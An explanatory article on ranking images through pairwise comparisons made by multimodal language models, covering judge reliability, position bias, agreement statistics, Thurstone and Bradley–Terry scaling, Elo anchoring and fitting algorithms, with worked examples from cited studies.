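# Ranking images with pairwise comparisons by multimodal language models, and how reliable the rankings are

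## What it means for a model to compare two images

A multimodal language model is a language model that accepts images as well as text. If it is shown two images and asked which has more of some quality, it will name one. Researchers collect many such answers and calculate a ranking from them, such as a ranking of streets by how safe they look or of photographs by how sharp they are. The method needs no training data, and one model can answer thousands of questions that would otherwise go to volunteers or paid raters. How reliable the ranking is depends on details of the question, the answer and the calculation, and most of those details are already present in a single comparison.

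In *Robots in the City*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied how a robot on the pavement changes the perceived safety of a street. They used an image generator to make day and night versions of three Seoul street scenes, with no robot, a small delivery robot or a humanoid. They then gave pairs of these images to two models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma4-26B.

Each request begins with standing instructions that tell the model to answer as a particular person and not to declare a tie. They also explain what the two robots do and state that the images differ only in the robot. The request then provides a card with the person's age, gender, occupation, income and home region, followed by the left image, the right image and the question "Which place looks safer?" The model returns structured text with two fields, a reason of one or two sentences and a choice of "left" or "right". The reason comes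 first, so the model has already written it when it produces the choice.

The program places the two images at random, so when the model answers "left", the program looks up which image was there and stores a line such as "delivery robot beat no robot, local road, night". It discards answers that fit neither option (two of Qwen's 9,000). The instructions direct the model to think about the robot's size, purpose and position, so the result concerns how the robot affects safety, which is narrower than the overall safety of the street.

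Other studies vary the labels and repeat the question. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026), which compares items of text, labels each pair with two random letters, asks every wording of the question in both orders, and samples several answers each time. It counts the readable answers in a table of wins. If streets A and B are compared 20 times, with 13 wins for A, 6 for B, and one unreadable answer, the table records the 13 and the 6 but not which street came first in each comparison. A might have won all ten comparisons in which it came first and only three of the others, so it is worth keeping a record of each comparison as well as the totals.

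### What the answer can look like

The Seoul study used a forced choice, which yields a winner even between two pictures that nobody could tell apart. A tie option avoids that. *Judge Anything* (2025), a test of multimodal models as judges, offered "first", "second" and "tie", switched the positions, ran everything three times and took the majority answer. But a tie option introduces a new unknown, because how close two items must be before a judge calls them equal can differ between judges.

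It is also possible to skip the chosen word and read a probability. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and before each token it computes a number, called a logit, for every candidate. Gambashidze, Sobolev and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoning Through Visual Human Preferences with VLMs and Soft Rewards*, let the answer "1" mean that a new image beats a fixed reference image and "0" mean that it loses. With f(1) and f(0) as the two logits, the probability of a win is

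p = e^f(1) / (e^f(0) + e^f(1)).

Logits of 2.0 and 1.0 give p = 0.73. The logits come from the first token of the answer if the model answers immediately, or from the verdict token after the reasoning if it reasons first, as it did here.

Recording the model's probability of choosing an image preserves the difference between 0.51 and 0.99, which a forced choice would store as the same win. But this is the probability of the model's next token, so 0.73 doesn't necessarily mean that 73 people in 100 would agree. *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (2026) offers some evidence that reading the probability without letting the model reason first does little harm. It reports that preferences read from the odds of two fixed answers largely match those the models show after reasoning. Its questions compared a text with an image, so the result applies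 to pairs of images only by analogy.

### Judges, items and scores

The judge is the person or model that makes the comparison. The items are the things being compared, and the attribute is the quality they are compared on. A statistical model can use the stored results to estimate a latent score for each item. This score is not observed directly, but is chosen so that differences between scores account for which item beat which. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) treats the score as the item's location on the attribute being measured.

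A judge's reliability is how consistently it gives the same result when a question is repeated or changed in ways that should not matter. Its validity is how closely the resulting scores track the attribute. Results from Jang and colleagues show that models can be consistent without agreeing with people. The two models they tested picked the same option 81% and 82% of the time when questions were repeated unchanged, and 74% and 75% of the time when the images were swapped. The models were far more consistent when comparing the humanoid with the delivery robot, at 92% to 94%. Yet they also differed most from people on that pair, choosing the humanoid in 4% and 7% of trials, compared with 24% for human respondents. The human figure is rough because there were only 25 respondents.

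A judge can also rate images one at a time or compare more than two. In a pointwise rating, it sees one item and gives it a number or a category. In a pairwise comparison it sees two, and in a listwise judgement it sees three or more and picks the best or puts them in order. *MLLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) compared the three formats, using a score from 1 to 5, a choice between two items, and a ranking of a whole batch without ties. *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses the same three, with ties now optional in pairwise comparisons.

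A model needs a threshold to classify a single image as safe or unsafe, but not to choose between two images. In *Multimodal Large Language Models Predict Urban Safety Perception*, Beneduce, Lepri and Luca (2025) showed four models one street image at a time and asked for "Safe" or "Unsafe". All four set the threshold for "Unsafe" too high, labelling between 5.5% and 24.9% of the images unsafe, compared with 51.0% in the human reference. *GenArena* (2026) supports the separate claim that pairwise comparisons also give more accurate results, though its evidence is for generated images. Pairwise comparison requires more questions. Rating 18 images takes 18 questions, but comparing every pair takes 18 × 17 / 2 = 153. The Seoul study needed only 18 pairs per simulated person because it compared robots only within the same scene.

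### Ranking images, or ranking what made them

Much published work on image comparison, including *GenArena*, ranks image generators rather than individual images. The best-known of these rankings come from public "arenas". *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) explains that in an arena, two generators receive the same text prompt, and a visitor sees both pictures without knowing which generator made which, then votes for one or declares a tie. The largest arena has millions of votes on more than 50 generators.

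When pairwise comparisons are used to rank image generators, each picture typically serves as a sample of its generator's work, and a win counts for the generator. If generator A beats generator B on 600 of 1,000 prompts, A ranks higher, even though B may have made the better picture on the other 400. A judge that errs at random on single pairs can still order the two generators correctly, because the errors average out over the thousand prompts. When the judge ranks a thousand individual photographs, its errors don't average out in this way, because each photograph appears in only a handful of comparisons. A good record at ranking generators is therefore weak evidence that the same judge can rank individual images.

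### Where the method comes from

The idea is about a century old. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, set out to measure things that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of a sample of handwriting. He started from the observation that people are inconsistent. The same person, faced with the same two samples on different days, sometimes prefers one and sometimes the other. Thurstone therefore supposed that each item evokes an impression that varies from occasion to occasion around a typical value, and that the item with the larger impression on the day wins. He defined the scale so that each item's impressions follow a normal distribution (the bell curve). In general form the law is

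S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂),

where S₁ and S₂ are the typical impressions of the two items, σ₁ and σ₂ measure how much each varies, r is the correlation between the two variations, and x₁₂ is the point on the standard bell curve that corresponds to the share of times item 1 wins. In the simplest case, which Thurstone called Case V, every item varies equally and independently, and the formula shrinks to S₁ − S₂ = 1.41 × x₁₂, in units of that common variation. If A beats B in 76 of 100 comparisons, x₁₂ is 0.71 and A sits 1.0 units above B. The Bradley–Terry model, now more common, replaces the bell curve with a logistic one.

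The distances between images on the scale are therefore estimated from how inconsistent the judgments are. If a judge always prefers A to B, we can tell that A is higher but not by how much. Language models can run on settings that make their answers nearly deterministic, and the variation then has to come from another source, such as several prompt wordings, several judges or the probabilities the model assigns to each answer.

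Thurstone acknowledged that his law allowed no "equal" answers and, for a group of judges, assumed that impressions followed a bell curve across people. He thought the second assumption was safe unless prejudice for or against some feature split the group. Another of his papers, *Three Psychophysical Laws*, points out that the proportions in the law are proportions of similar judgements, with no objective standard for calling any of them correct.

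The web made it possible to collect such judgements from crowds. For *The Collaborative Image of The City*, Salesses, Schechtner and Hidalgo (2013) built a site called Place Pulse, which showed random pairs of street images from New York, Boston, Linz and Salzburg and asked which place looked safer, more upper-class or more unique. Participants could also click "equal". The site gathered 208,738 votes on 4,136 images from 7,872 participants. To check reliability, the researchers computed image scores from separate sets of votes and estimated that, with all the votes, the two sets of scores would share 86% of their variance for safety but only 56% for uniqueness. To check validity, they compared the scores with homicides across New York zip codes and found that perceived safety correlated with homicides after controlling for income, population, area and age.

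*Deep Learning the City* (Dubey, Naik and colleagues, 2016) extended the project to Place Pulse 2.0, the dataset that most later work on street images uses. It has 110,988 images from 56 cities and 1,169,078 comparisons by 81,630 online volunteers, who answered six questions: which place looks safer, livelier, more boring, wealthier, more depressing or more beautiful. Safety drew the most answers, 370,134. Despite the dataset's size, each image took part in only 3.35 comparisons per question on average, whereas Salesses and colleagues had found that a reproducible ranking needs 22 to 32 votes per image. When a model disagrees with the Place Pulse score of a particular street, that score may rest on only about three volunteers' votes.

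In 2024, Zhu, Sui and colleagues tested multimodal models in the same format in *2AFC Prompting of Large Multimodal Models for Image Quality Assessment*, using the two-alternative forced choice (2AFC) from psychology. They presented a first and a second image, asked "Which image has better visual quality?", then asked again with the images swapped. The main test used photographs and artificially damaged images that people had already rated.

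Of the five models, GPT-4V, then OpenAI's model for images, chose the same image in both orders for 82% of pairs. The four open models did so for between 19% and 43%, below the 50% expected from random choice, because they favoured a position. Two of them picked the second image more than 70% of the time, and another picked the first about 80% of the time. GPT-4V's accuracy was 0.646. The paper defines accuracy over the consistent pairs alone, but the accuracy figures in its tables never exceed the consistency figures, which suggests that they are shares of all pairs. If so, GPT-4V agreed with people on about 78% of the pairs where it was consistent. On finer distinctions, between two strengths of the same damage, its consistency fell to 42%, against 91% for one human volunteer. When the damage was very slight and only its type differed, the volunteer chose the same image in both orders just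 41% of the time. All five models are long out of date, but the study's design, which uses both orders for every pair and reports consistency and accuracy separately, is still useful.

### How to measure agreement

Pair accuracy is the share of pairs on which the judge picks the image that people, or some other reference, ranked higher. If people and a model each judge ten pairs and pick the same image in seven, pair accuracy is 70%. Guessing gives 50%, so the useful range is from 50% to 100%. Accuracy also depends on which pairs are tested. A street with burnt-out cars is easy to compare with a garden suburb, and a test full of such pairs inflates any judge's accuracy.

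Rank correlation measures how closely two whole rankings agree. Spearman's ρ, the usual version, takes the difference d between each item's two positions and computes 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) for n items. If people rank five streets A, B, C, D, E and a model ranks them B, A, C, D, E, then A and B each differ by one place, so Σd² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Identical orders give 1 and reversed orders give −1. *Leveraging Multimodal LLMs for Built Environment and Housing Attribute Assessment* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.77 between Gemma 3 27B's ratings of building condition and average human ratings, over 1,281 street images.

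A correlation doesn't measure whether two sets of scores vary by the same amount. In the study by Beneduce and colleagues, the share of images a model called unsafe in each city had a linear correlation of 0.60 to 0.71 with the human share, so the models recovered much of the pattern. But a rise of ten percentage points in the human share corresponded to a rise of only two to six points in the models' share.

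Chance-corrected agreement measures how much more often judges agree than they would by chance. For two judges, Cohen's κ is (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement), where expected agreement is how often they would agree if they chose independently but each picked each option at the same overall rate. Suppose people prefer the delivery robot to the humanoid in 80 pairs out of 100, and a judge picks the delivery robot every time without looking. Observed agreement is 80%, but expected agreement is also 80%, so κ is 0. Fleiss' κ covers larger panels, and Krippendorff's α also works when some judges haven't judged every item.

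The same result can look quite different in these units. In *UrbanAlign*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, a plain forced choice between paired images from Place Pulse 2.0. On safety it reached a pair accuracy of 61.9% and a κ of 0.23. Both numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how well people agree with each other. When the team split the human votes in half, the halves agreed on about 82% of the safety pairs, so the model's accuracy was roughly a third of the way from chance (50%) to human agreement. Mushkani (2026), in *Benchmarks for Vision-Language Models in Urban Perception Should Be Reliability-Aware and Negotiated*, argues that human agreement should always be reported beside the model's score. In that study, twelve people from Montreal community groups described 100 street scenes along 30 dimensions, and the models tended to match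 them best on the dimensions where the people agreed with one another. A low score on a quality such as comfort may therefore mean that the model judges it poorly or that people themselves disagree about it.

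## Comparing two images versus scoring one

Judges are often more consistent and more accurate when they compare two images than when they rate each one separately. The usual explanation is that people use number scales differently, so one person may give a 3 to an image that another would give a 4. Judges don't give numbers when they compare images, so they don't need to share a scale. Each step of this argument needs some qualification, and comparison works for language models for somewhat different reasons than it does for people.

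### How judges use a scale

People use rating scales differently. Hoeijmakers, Martens and colleagues (2024), in *How subjective CT image quality assessment becomes surprisingly reliable*, had five radiologists and a trainee grade abdominal CT scans from 1 to 5. Some used the whole range, others gave mostly 3s and 4s, and sometimes one observer gave a 2 to a scan that another gave a 5. *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (2018), a paper about combining reviewers' scores, describes a common remedy, which is to keep each person's ranking of the items and discard the numbers.

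A harsh judge doesn't distort a ranking if every judge rates every item. If one radiologist gives every scan exactly one point less than another does, both rank the scans in the same order. But when judges rate different items, the items given to lenient judges have an advantage. Rankings are also less informative when a judge uses only a few of the grades. If someone gives fifty scans only 3s and 4s, all the scans with the same grade are tied.

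Using a single model to rate every image avoids differences in scale between judges, but the model must still apply its own scale consistently across hundreds of separate requests, each showing only one image. It must also use enough of the scale to tell the images apart. In *WeGenBench*, a test of image generators, Liang, Li and colleagues (2026) had a model deduct points for flaws, and a great many images ended up with a 7 or an 8. In *GenArena*, Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, scored images from 0 to 10 and gave both images the same score in 23.5% of pairs where people preferred one.

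### When people do both

Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had the same experts rate and compare the same images. Their dataset, PPaint, contains 150 Chinese paintings, with 50 each of flowers and birds, landscapes, and figures. Fifteen specialists from fine-arts academies, five per category, first rated every painting in their category from 1 to 5 on brush technique, colour, composition, artistic conception and overall quality. After two days' rest, they compared the paintings two at a time on the same qualities and could declare a tie. Each expert compared 612 of the 1,225 possible pairs. Counting each quality separately, the experts gave 3,750 ratings and made 45,900 comparisons.

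The team turned each expert's answers into a ranking of 50 paintings. For the comparisons it used Elo, the chess rating system, which the next section explains. It then measured how far the five rankings agreed, using Kendall's W:

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n)).

Here m experts rank n paintings, and S is the sum, over all paintings, of the squared difference between the painting's rank total and the average rank total. W is 1 when every expert gives the same order and close to 0 when the orders have nothing in common. Averaged over categories and qualities, W was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. This means that two experts' rankings correlated on average at about 0.74 when they compared and 0.62 when they rated. The team also repeatedly split the five experts into two groups and correlated the groups' rankings, which gave 0.836 for comparisons and 0.757 for ratings.

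The experts could look at reference paintings for each grade the whole time they were rating, which helped the ratings. Two other parts of the design helped the comparisons. Everyone rated first, so they already knew the paintings when they compared them. For each quality, a painting also took part in about 24 comparisons per expert but got only one rating, so the comparison rankings rest on far more answers. A fairer test takes the 612 pairs one at a time and uses each expert's ratings to work out which painting would have won. On this test, the experts still agreed more when they compared. All five agreed on 42.4% of pairs when comparing, against 28.7% when rating, and Fleiss' κ was 0.373 against 0.306.

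The comparisons also took about 108 hours of expert time, against about 7 for the ratings. One expert's comparisons took roughly seven hours and gave rankings that correlated at 0.860 with the full panel's. Three experts' ratings took less than an hour and a half in total and correlated at 0.910 with the full panel's ratings. These correlations use different reference rankings, so we can't use them to tell which method orders images better. They do suggest that when expert time is scarce, adding a few raters may be a better use of it than switching to comparisons.

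In the CT study, too, observers agreed more but took longer when they compared images instead of rating them. Hoeijmakers and colleagues measured agreement with an intraclass correlation, which is 1 when observers agree completely. It rose from 0.665 for ratings to 0.785 for comparisons on scans that varied a lot in quality, and from 0.276 to 0.562 on scans that were more alike. With six observers, the margins of error are wide and overlap. Comparing took about three times as long, even though a sorting procedure cut the number of pairs from 1,225 to around 220. Four of the six observers repeated their own judgements more consistently when comparing, one did about equally well, and one did worse.

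Agreement among experts does not establish accuracy, and paintings have no right answer to check against. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) used seven tasks, most of which had right answers. They gave each task to 100 online workers, randomly assigned either to give numbers or to pick the larger of two items. Comparing produced fewer errors in every task. Workers put two people's ages in the wrong order 13% of the time when they compared photographs and 17% of the time when they estimated each age. For distances between cities, the error rates were 17% for comparing and 46% for estimating.

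This result is evidence that ratings can hold less information than direct comparisons, even though two ratings can be turned into a comparison and not the other way around. Ratings would hold at least as much information if people compared two things by first scoring both in their heads, but the error rates suggest that they don't.

But a comparison with less noise can still be the worse buy, because it yields only "this one" or "that one" while a rating out of 100 yields much more. Shah and colleagues worked out when each format wins. Suppose there are d items and n answers, and the noise in a rating has standard deviation σ_c. The best achievable squared error per item is then dσ_c²/n. For comparisons with noise σ_o, under Thurstone's Case V model, it lies between

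0.0008κ × dσ_o²/n and (5/κ²) × dσ_o²/n,

where κ = Φ(2B/σ_o) × (1 − Φ(2B/σ_o)), B is the furthest any item's true score can lie from the average, and Φ(x) is the share of the standard bell curve below x. Both errors shrink at the same rate as answers accumulate, so the noise decides. If the items are very far apart relative to the noise, κ is tiny and the upper limit on the error is large, because nearly every comparison goes the way everyone expected and carries little information about distance. κ can never exceed a quarter, so the formula guarantees a win for comparisons only if their noise is below about a ninth of the noise in ratings. The limits are loose and the real threshold is probably much easier to meet. The paper's practical advice is to try both formats on a few items with known answers.

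### When models do both

*GenArena* tested both methods on the same models, using pairs of generated or edited images for which people had already chosen a winner. In one condition the model scored each image separately and the higher score won, and in the other it saw both images and chose one. The table gives each model's pair accuracy in per cent, first for scoring and then for comparing.

| Judge | Generated images (GenAI-Bench) | Edited images (GenAI-Bench) | Edited images (EditScore-Bench) |
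|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 49.1 → 60.5 | 73.4 → 83.9 | 58.3 → 83.7 |
| GLM-4.6V Flash | 48.2 → 54.7 | 73.2 → 81.3 | 68.3 → 87.2 |
| InternVL 3.5 8B | 50.7 → 61.9 | 66.4 → 83.1 | 53.4 → 75.0 |
| UnifiedReward | 64.2 → 67.0 | 81.5 → 82.5 | 75.0 → 73.3 |

The three general-purpose models did better with comparison than with scoring on every test, often by ten points or more. UnifiedReward is a version of Qwen3-VL-8B further trained as a reward model, which scores outputs the way people would. It gained little from comparison on the first two tests and lost 1.7 points on the third. A plausible reason is that its training had already given it a usable scoring scale, which left less room for comparison to improve its results.

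Part of the most striking gain, from 58.3% to 83.7%, comes from counting ties as misses. When Qwen3-VL-8B rated the images, it scored the better one higher in 58.3% of pairs, the worse one higher in 18.2%, and both equally in 23.5%. Breaking the ties at random would have raised the accuracy of rating to about 70%, leaving a gain of nearly 14 points, which is still large.

Making the model pick a winner matters as much as showing it two images. When *GenArena* allowed ties, the model called a tie in nearly 40% of the pairs where people saw a winner, and its accuracy across all such pairs fell from 83.9% to 54.9%. The 83.9% matches the accuracy of comparison on GenAI-Bench's edited images, where scoring images one at a time reached 73.4%, so comparison with a tie option appears to have done worse than scoring.

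The same study measured consistency by running Qwen3-VL-8B five times on each pair and treating the runs as five judges. On all four sets of pairs, agreement between the runs (Krippendorff's α) was 0.13 or 0.14 higher for comparisons than for single-image scores, for example 0.71 against 0.58 on EditScore-Bench. Some of this gap again comes from coarse scores. If a model scores two images 7 and 7 in one run and 7 and 8 in the next, a tie becomes a win, which counts as a disagreement.

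The study's best-known result comes from ranking seven image-editing systems and checking the order against the ranking on LMArena, a public arena. The ranking from comparisons had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the arena's, and the ranking from ratings only 0.36. This is much weaker evidence in favor of comparison than the table above, where the same models answered both ways. Here, Qwen3-VL-8B made the comparisons, while the ratings came from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and were mostly taken from other papers. With only seven systems, a few misplacements also change the correlation a lot. In the ratings order, three systems were each three places away from their arena position, and those three account for three quarters of the shortfall from a perfect correlation.

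Comparing also works better than scoring for individual images. Zhao and colleagues had Qwen3-VL-8B judge the PPaint paintings both ways. Its comparisons had an average rank correlation of 0.638 with the experts' scores, while its ratings had one of 0.504. This may have favored comparing, because the order of the experts' scores came from the experts' own comparisons. *Action-Aligned Retrieval with Pairwise Multimodal Reranking for Text-Based Person Anomaly Search* (2026) used a newer model, Qwen3.5-9B, to find the picture of a person that best fitted a written description. The right picture came first in 84.9% of searches when the model compared candidates and 80.1% when it scored them.

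### What a comparison can exaggerate

Any difference between two images is easier to notice when they are side by side, including one irrelevant to the question. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested this with models that judge text. They recorded which of two answers a model preferred, rewrote the losing answer to make it sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering, and asked again. The preference flipped in about 35% of cases when the model compared the answers directly and in 9% when it scored each one separately. The researchers also built pairs of answers that followed their instructions equally well. The models gave both answers the same score in 85% to 93% of these pairs, depending on the model, but declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of comparisons.

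Ratings do well here and did badly in *GenArena* because a coarse scale often gives two items the same score, which is right when they are equally good and wrong when one is better. Tests will therefore favour comparison if people clearly prefer one item in each pair, and ratings if the items are equally good. A set of street photographs will normally contain both kinds of pair.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found a related problem, again with text. Two small OpenAI models scored two sets of answers almost identically, with average gaps of 0.19 and 0.36 on a ten-point scale. When the same models had to choose between answers, their choice changed for many questions when the question was repeated.

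Comparison also doesn't help a model that can't see the difference between two images. Liang and colleagues had open models judge pairs of generated images in Elo-style matches, and the models missed small deformations. When the models had to pick a winner without a reference image, they sometimes searched for faults and gave incoherent reasons.

Models can also share a mistaken view of what they are comparing. *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026) asked three models and three people which of two images expressed a given value orientation more strongly, with "about the same" as a third option. Across 60 pairs of images, two models agreed with each other 74% of the time on average, and two people 54%. Although the models were more consistent with each other, their majority answer matched the people's on only 38% of pairs. The people's own disagreement shows that the question was hard.

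### What ratings are good for

Rating images takes far fewer model calls than comparing every pair. Comparing each image with only a few others reduces the number of calls, but as *Think Before You Score* (2026) points out, an image's score then depends on which images it was compared with. Rating has less of an advantage if only the best image matters, since finding one winner among ten takes nine comparisons. The picture search above used slightly fewer model calls for comparing than for scoring.

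Money saved by making fewer comparisons can also go towards a better model. On PPaint, Qwen3-VL-8B needed 1,225 comparisons per category and quality to reach its correlation of 0.638. The larger Qwen3-VL-32B reached 0.663 with one rating per painting, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 0.746. Zhao and colleagues also found a method that needs comparisons only during training. They had the 8B model compare unlabelled paintings, converted the results into scores, and trained the same model to reproduce the order of those scores. The trained model rated each painting on its own and reached 0.709, higher than the original model had reached with comparisons. In *Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) similarly trained a model on other models' comparisons to predict how particular people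 would react to news posts and to requests that might be harmful.

A rating can also show how good an image is, not just whether it is better than others. If ten photographs are all blurred, a ranking still puts one first and doesn't show that they are all blurred. *WeGenBench* and *GenArena* both rank generators, but a ranking alone doesn't show whether any generator is good enough. *Looks Right, Works Right* (2026), which tests how well models build mobile apps from designs, ranks the models by having a judge order their outputs. It also uses a separate set of ratings to report that no model scores above 3 out of 5. Similarly, a hospital needs a quality threshold to decide whether a scan is good enough for a diagnosis.

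An image's absolute level of quality may matter even more when the judgements are used to train an image generator. In *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained one reward model on human ratings and another on human comparisons, then used each to improve the same generator. They preferred the images from the rating-based version, which they attributed to ratings recording how good an image is, not only which of two is better. Their evidence is a handful of example images. The format may also not be the cause, because the annotators who compared images were told to put faithfulness to the prompt first, while those who rated them scored quality and freedom from errors.

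Ratings can also be compared across sets of images, provided that the judges of each set use the scale the same way. If one team uses pairwise comparisons to rank streets in Seoul and another does the same for Boston, and no pair contains a street from each city, the rankings don't show how Seoul's streets compare with Boston's.

### Using ratings to anchor a comparison scale

Zhao and colleagues used comparisons to order the paintings and a few ratings to set the scale. For each category and quality, they chose up to two paintings at each of grades 2, 3 and 4 as anchors, picking those whose ratings varied least between experts. They left out grades 1 and 5 because scores at the ends of a scale are hard to calibrate.

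Every painting starts with an Elo score of 1500. The program goes through all the comparisons 150 times, each time raising the winner's score and lowering the loser's. After each pass it moves every anchor 15% of the way back towards a target, and the targets for neighbouring grades are 400 points apart. An anchor with a target of 1900 that has drifted to 1800 would go to 1815. The other paintings have no target and move only through their wins and losses. At the end, an S-shaped curve converts each Elo score q into a grade between 1 and 5:

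grade = 1 + 4 / (1 + e^−(aq + b)).

The team fitted a and b so that the anchors came out close to their average ratings. As a check, it repeated the calculation with a version of the Bradley–Terry model that allows for ties, using the same anchors. The two sets of grades differed by 0.16 points on average, compared with 0.28 without anchors.

So the anchors do steady the scale, but the check can't show that their grades are right, because both calculations use them. Comparison between categories is the weak point, because five experts supplied the anchors for landscapes and five others supplied those for flower paintings. The average ratings given by each of the fifteen experts ranged from 2.30 to 3.65. A landscape's 3.8 is better than a flower painting's 3.5 only if both panels used the scale the same way. Pairwise comparisons were supposed to remove the need to assume this about individual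 judges, but the anchors require the same assumption about whole panels.

Liang and colleagues also gave their model judge anchors, after it had trouble comparing images without them. Human experts picked 180 reference images, three for each of six quality levels in ten subject areas. The judge sees a new image beside a reference from the middle of the range and decides whether it is worse, equal or better. The program then moves to worse or better references based on the answer. It swaps the images' left and right positions between questions, and it caps the grade of any image with a structural fault, however attractive the image is. The resulting ranking of 16 generators had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the experts' ranking, compared with 0.24 for the best of the older automatic scores. On single pairs of images, when the anchored grades favored one image, they agreed with the experts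 only 61% of the time.

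## Turning pair results into a ranking

The simplest way to turn pair results into a ranking is to count how often each image won. That works if the judge compares every pair equally often. Otherwise an image's win rate depends partly on which images it was compared with, as Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer point out in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2026).

Suppose street A beats street B in 10 of 15 comparisons, street C beats street D in 10 of 15, and B beats C in two of three. The win rates are 67% for A, 61% for C, 39% for B and 33% for D. C's rate is far higher than B's, although B won most of their direct comparisons. B's record looks worse because B was compared mostly with A, while C was compared mostly with D. To correct for opponent strength, a method has to estimate the strengths of all the streets at the same time.

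### The Bradley–Terry model

The Bradley–Terry model gives each item i a positive strength πᵢ and sets the chance that i beats j at

P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ).

The latent score is the natural logarithm of the strength, so the log-odds of a win equal the difference between the two scores. Doubling every strength changes none of the probabilities, because they depend only on the ratios between strengths. *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (Newman, 2022) scales the strengths so that their geometric mean is 1. An item with a strength of 3 then has 3-to-1 odds of beating an average item.

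To estimate the strengths, write wᵢⱼ for the number of times i beat j. If the comparisons are independent, the probability of the whole set of results is

L = ∏ (πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ))^wᵢⱼ,

where the product runs over every ordered pair of items. This is the likelihood, and the best-fitting strengths are those that make it as large as possible. Setting the derivative of its logarithm to zero gives one condition for each item:

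Σⱼ wᵢⱼ = Σⱼ nᵢⱼ × πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ),

where nᵢⱼ is the number of times i and j met. The left side is the number of comparisons that item i won, and the right side is the number it should win on average, given its strength and its opponents' strengths. The best fit is therefore the one in which every item's expected wins equal its observed wins.

For a full example, take three images and 15 judgements per pair. A beats B 10–5, B beats C 10–5, and A beats C 12–3. The first two results suggest strength ratios of 2 to 1, and the third suggests 4 to 1, so strengths of 4, 2 and 1 should fit. The expected wins are

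A: 15 × 4/6 + 15 × 4/5 = 10 + 12 = 22

B: 15 × 2/6 + 15 × 2/3 = 5 + 10 = 15

C: 15 × 1/3 + 15 × 1/5 = 5 + 3 = 8

and these match the observed wins exactly. The Elo scale used in chess is the same model in different units, with a rating of 400 × log₁₀ π plus a constant. A is therefore 400 × log₁₀ 2, or about 120 points, above B, which is another 120 above C. For the four streets, the fitted strengths are 8, 4, 2 and 1 in alphabetical order, which puts B back above C.

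Real results rarely fit this neatly. If A had beaten C only 9–6, with the other results unchanged, the best fit would shrink both gaps to about 64 points. It would predict 8.9 wins for A over B and 10.1 over C, when the actual numbers were 10 and 9. The predicted wins still add up to A's actual total of 19, as the condition requires. The fitted scores don't show this mismatch, so it is worth comparing the prediction for each pair with the actual result.

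When every pair of images is compared equally often, a stronger image always has more expected wins, so the Bradley–Terry model gives the same order as counting wins and adds only the distances between images. The two orders can differ only when some pairs are compared more often than others, which is normal for large sets of images.

### Finding the strengths

The conditions have no general solution in closed form, but a program can start with every strength at 1 and improve them step by step. The classic method, which the mathematician Ernst Zermelo published in 1929, replaces each strength in turn with

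πᵢ = (wins of i) / [Σⱼ nᵢⱼ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)].

Newman rearranged the same conditions into a different step:

πᵢ = [Σⱼ wᵢⱼ πⱼ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)] / [Σⱼ wⱼᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)].

After one pass through the three-image example, Zermelo's step gives strengths in the ratio 2.4 : 1.8 : 1 and Newman's gives 3.6 : 2.2 : 1, already close to 4 : 2 : 1. On artificial data with 1,000 players and 50,000 games, Zermelo's method took 1,270 passes on average and Newman's took 12. Newman also tested both methods on 9,097 face photographs, using 247,531 judgements people had made of who looked older. Zermelo's method needed 911 passes and Newman's needed 22.

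With the faster method, the program must update the strengths one at a time and use each new value immediately. If it updates them all at once, the strengths may never converge, as Han, Lu and Xu describe in *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026). For a single ranking of a few hundred images, both methods take much less time than the judge, but speed matters when the program must refit the model thousands of times to estimate uncertainty.

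Spectral methods get the scores from a random walk. In *Rank Centrality* (2012), a walker on one item picks another at random and moves there with a probability proportional to how often that item beat the current one. An item's score is the long-run share of time the walker spends on it. In the example, a walker on A who picks B moves there a third of the time, and a walker on B who picks A moves there two thirds of the time. Equally many moves therefore go each way if the walker spends twice as long on A as on B. Moves between the other pairs also balance when the shares of time are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, which are again in the ratio 4 : 2 : 1. *Top-K Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (2016) gives the general argument that, with unlimited comparisons per pair, the walk recovers the Bradley–Terry strengths exactly, provided that the comparisons connect all the items.

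With limited data, the walk and the best fit differ slightly. Luce Spectral Ranking, which Maystre and Grossglauser proposed in 2015, narrows this gap. It uses the number of wins instead of the share, so pairs with more comparisons carry more weight. Its first solution is an approximation. The program can then divide each win count by the current πᵢ + πⱼ, solve the walk again and repeat, which leads to the exact Bradley–Terry fit. This works because the best-fit condition can also be written as

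Σⱼ wᵢⱼ πⱼ / (πᵢ + πⱼ) = Σⱼ wⱼᵢ πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ),

and with those weights the left side is the flow of walkers into item i and the right side is the flow out of it.

### Ties, clean sweeps and missing links

The easiest way to handle a tie is to give each image half a win. Fractions cause no trouble in the formulas, so a model's stated probability can enter the same way, with 0.73 of a win for one image and 0.27 for the other. A more careful approach is Davidson's extension of the model, which Newman also covers. It gives ties a probability of their own:

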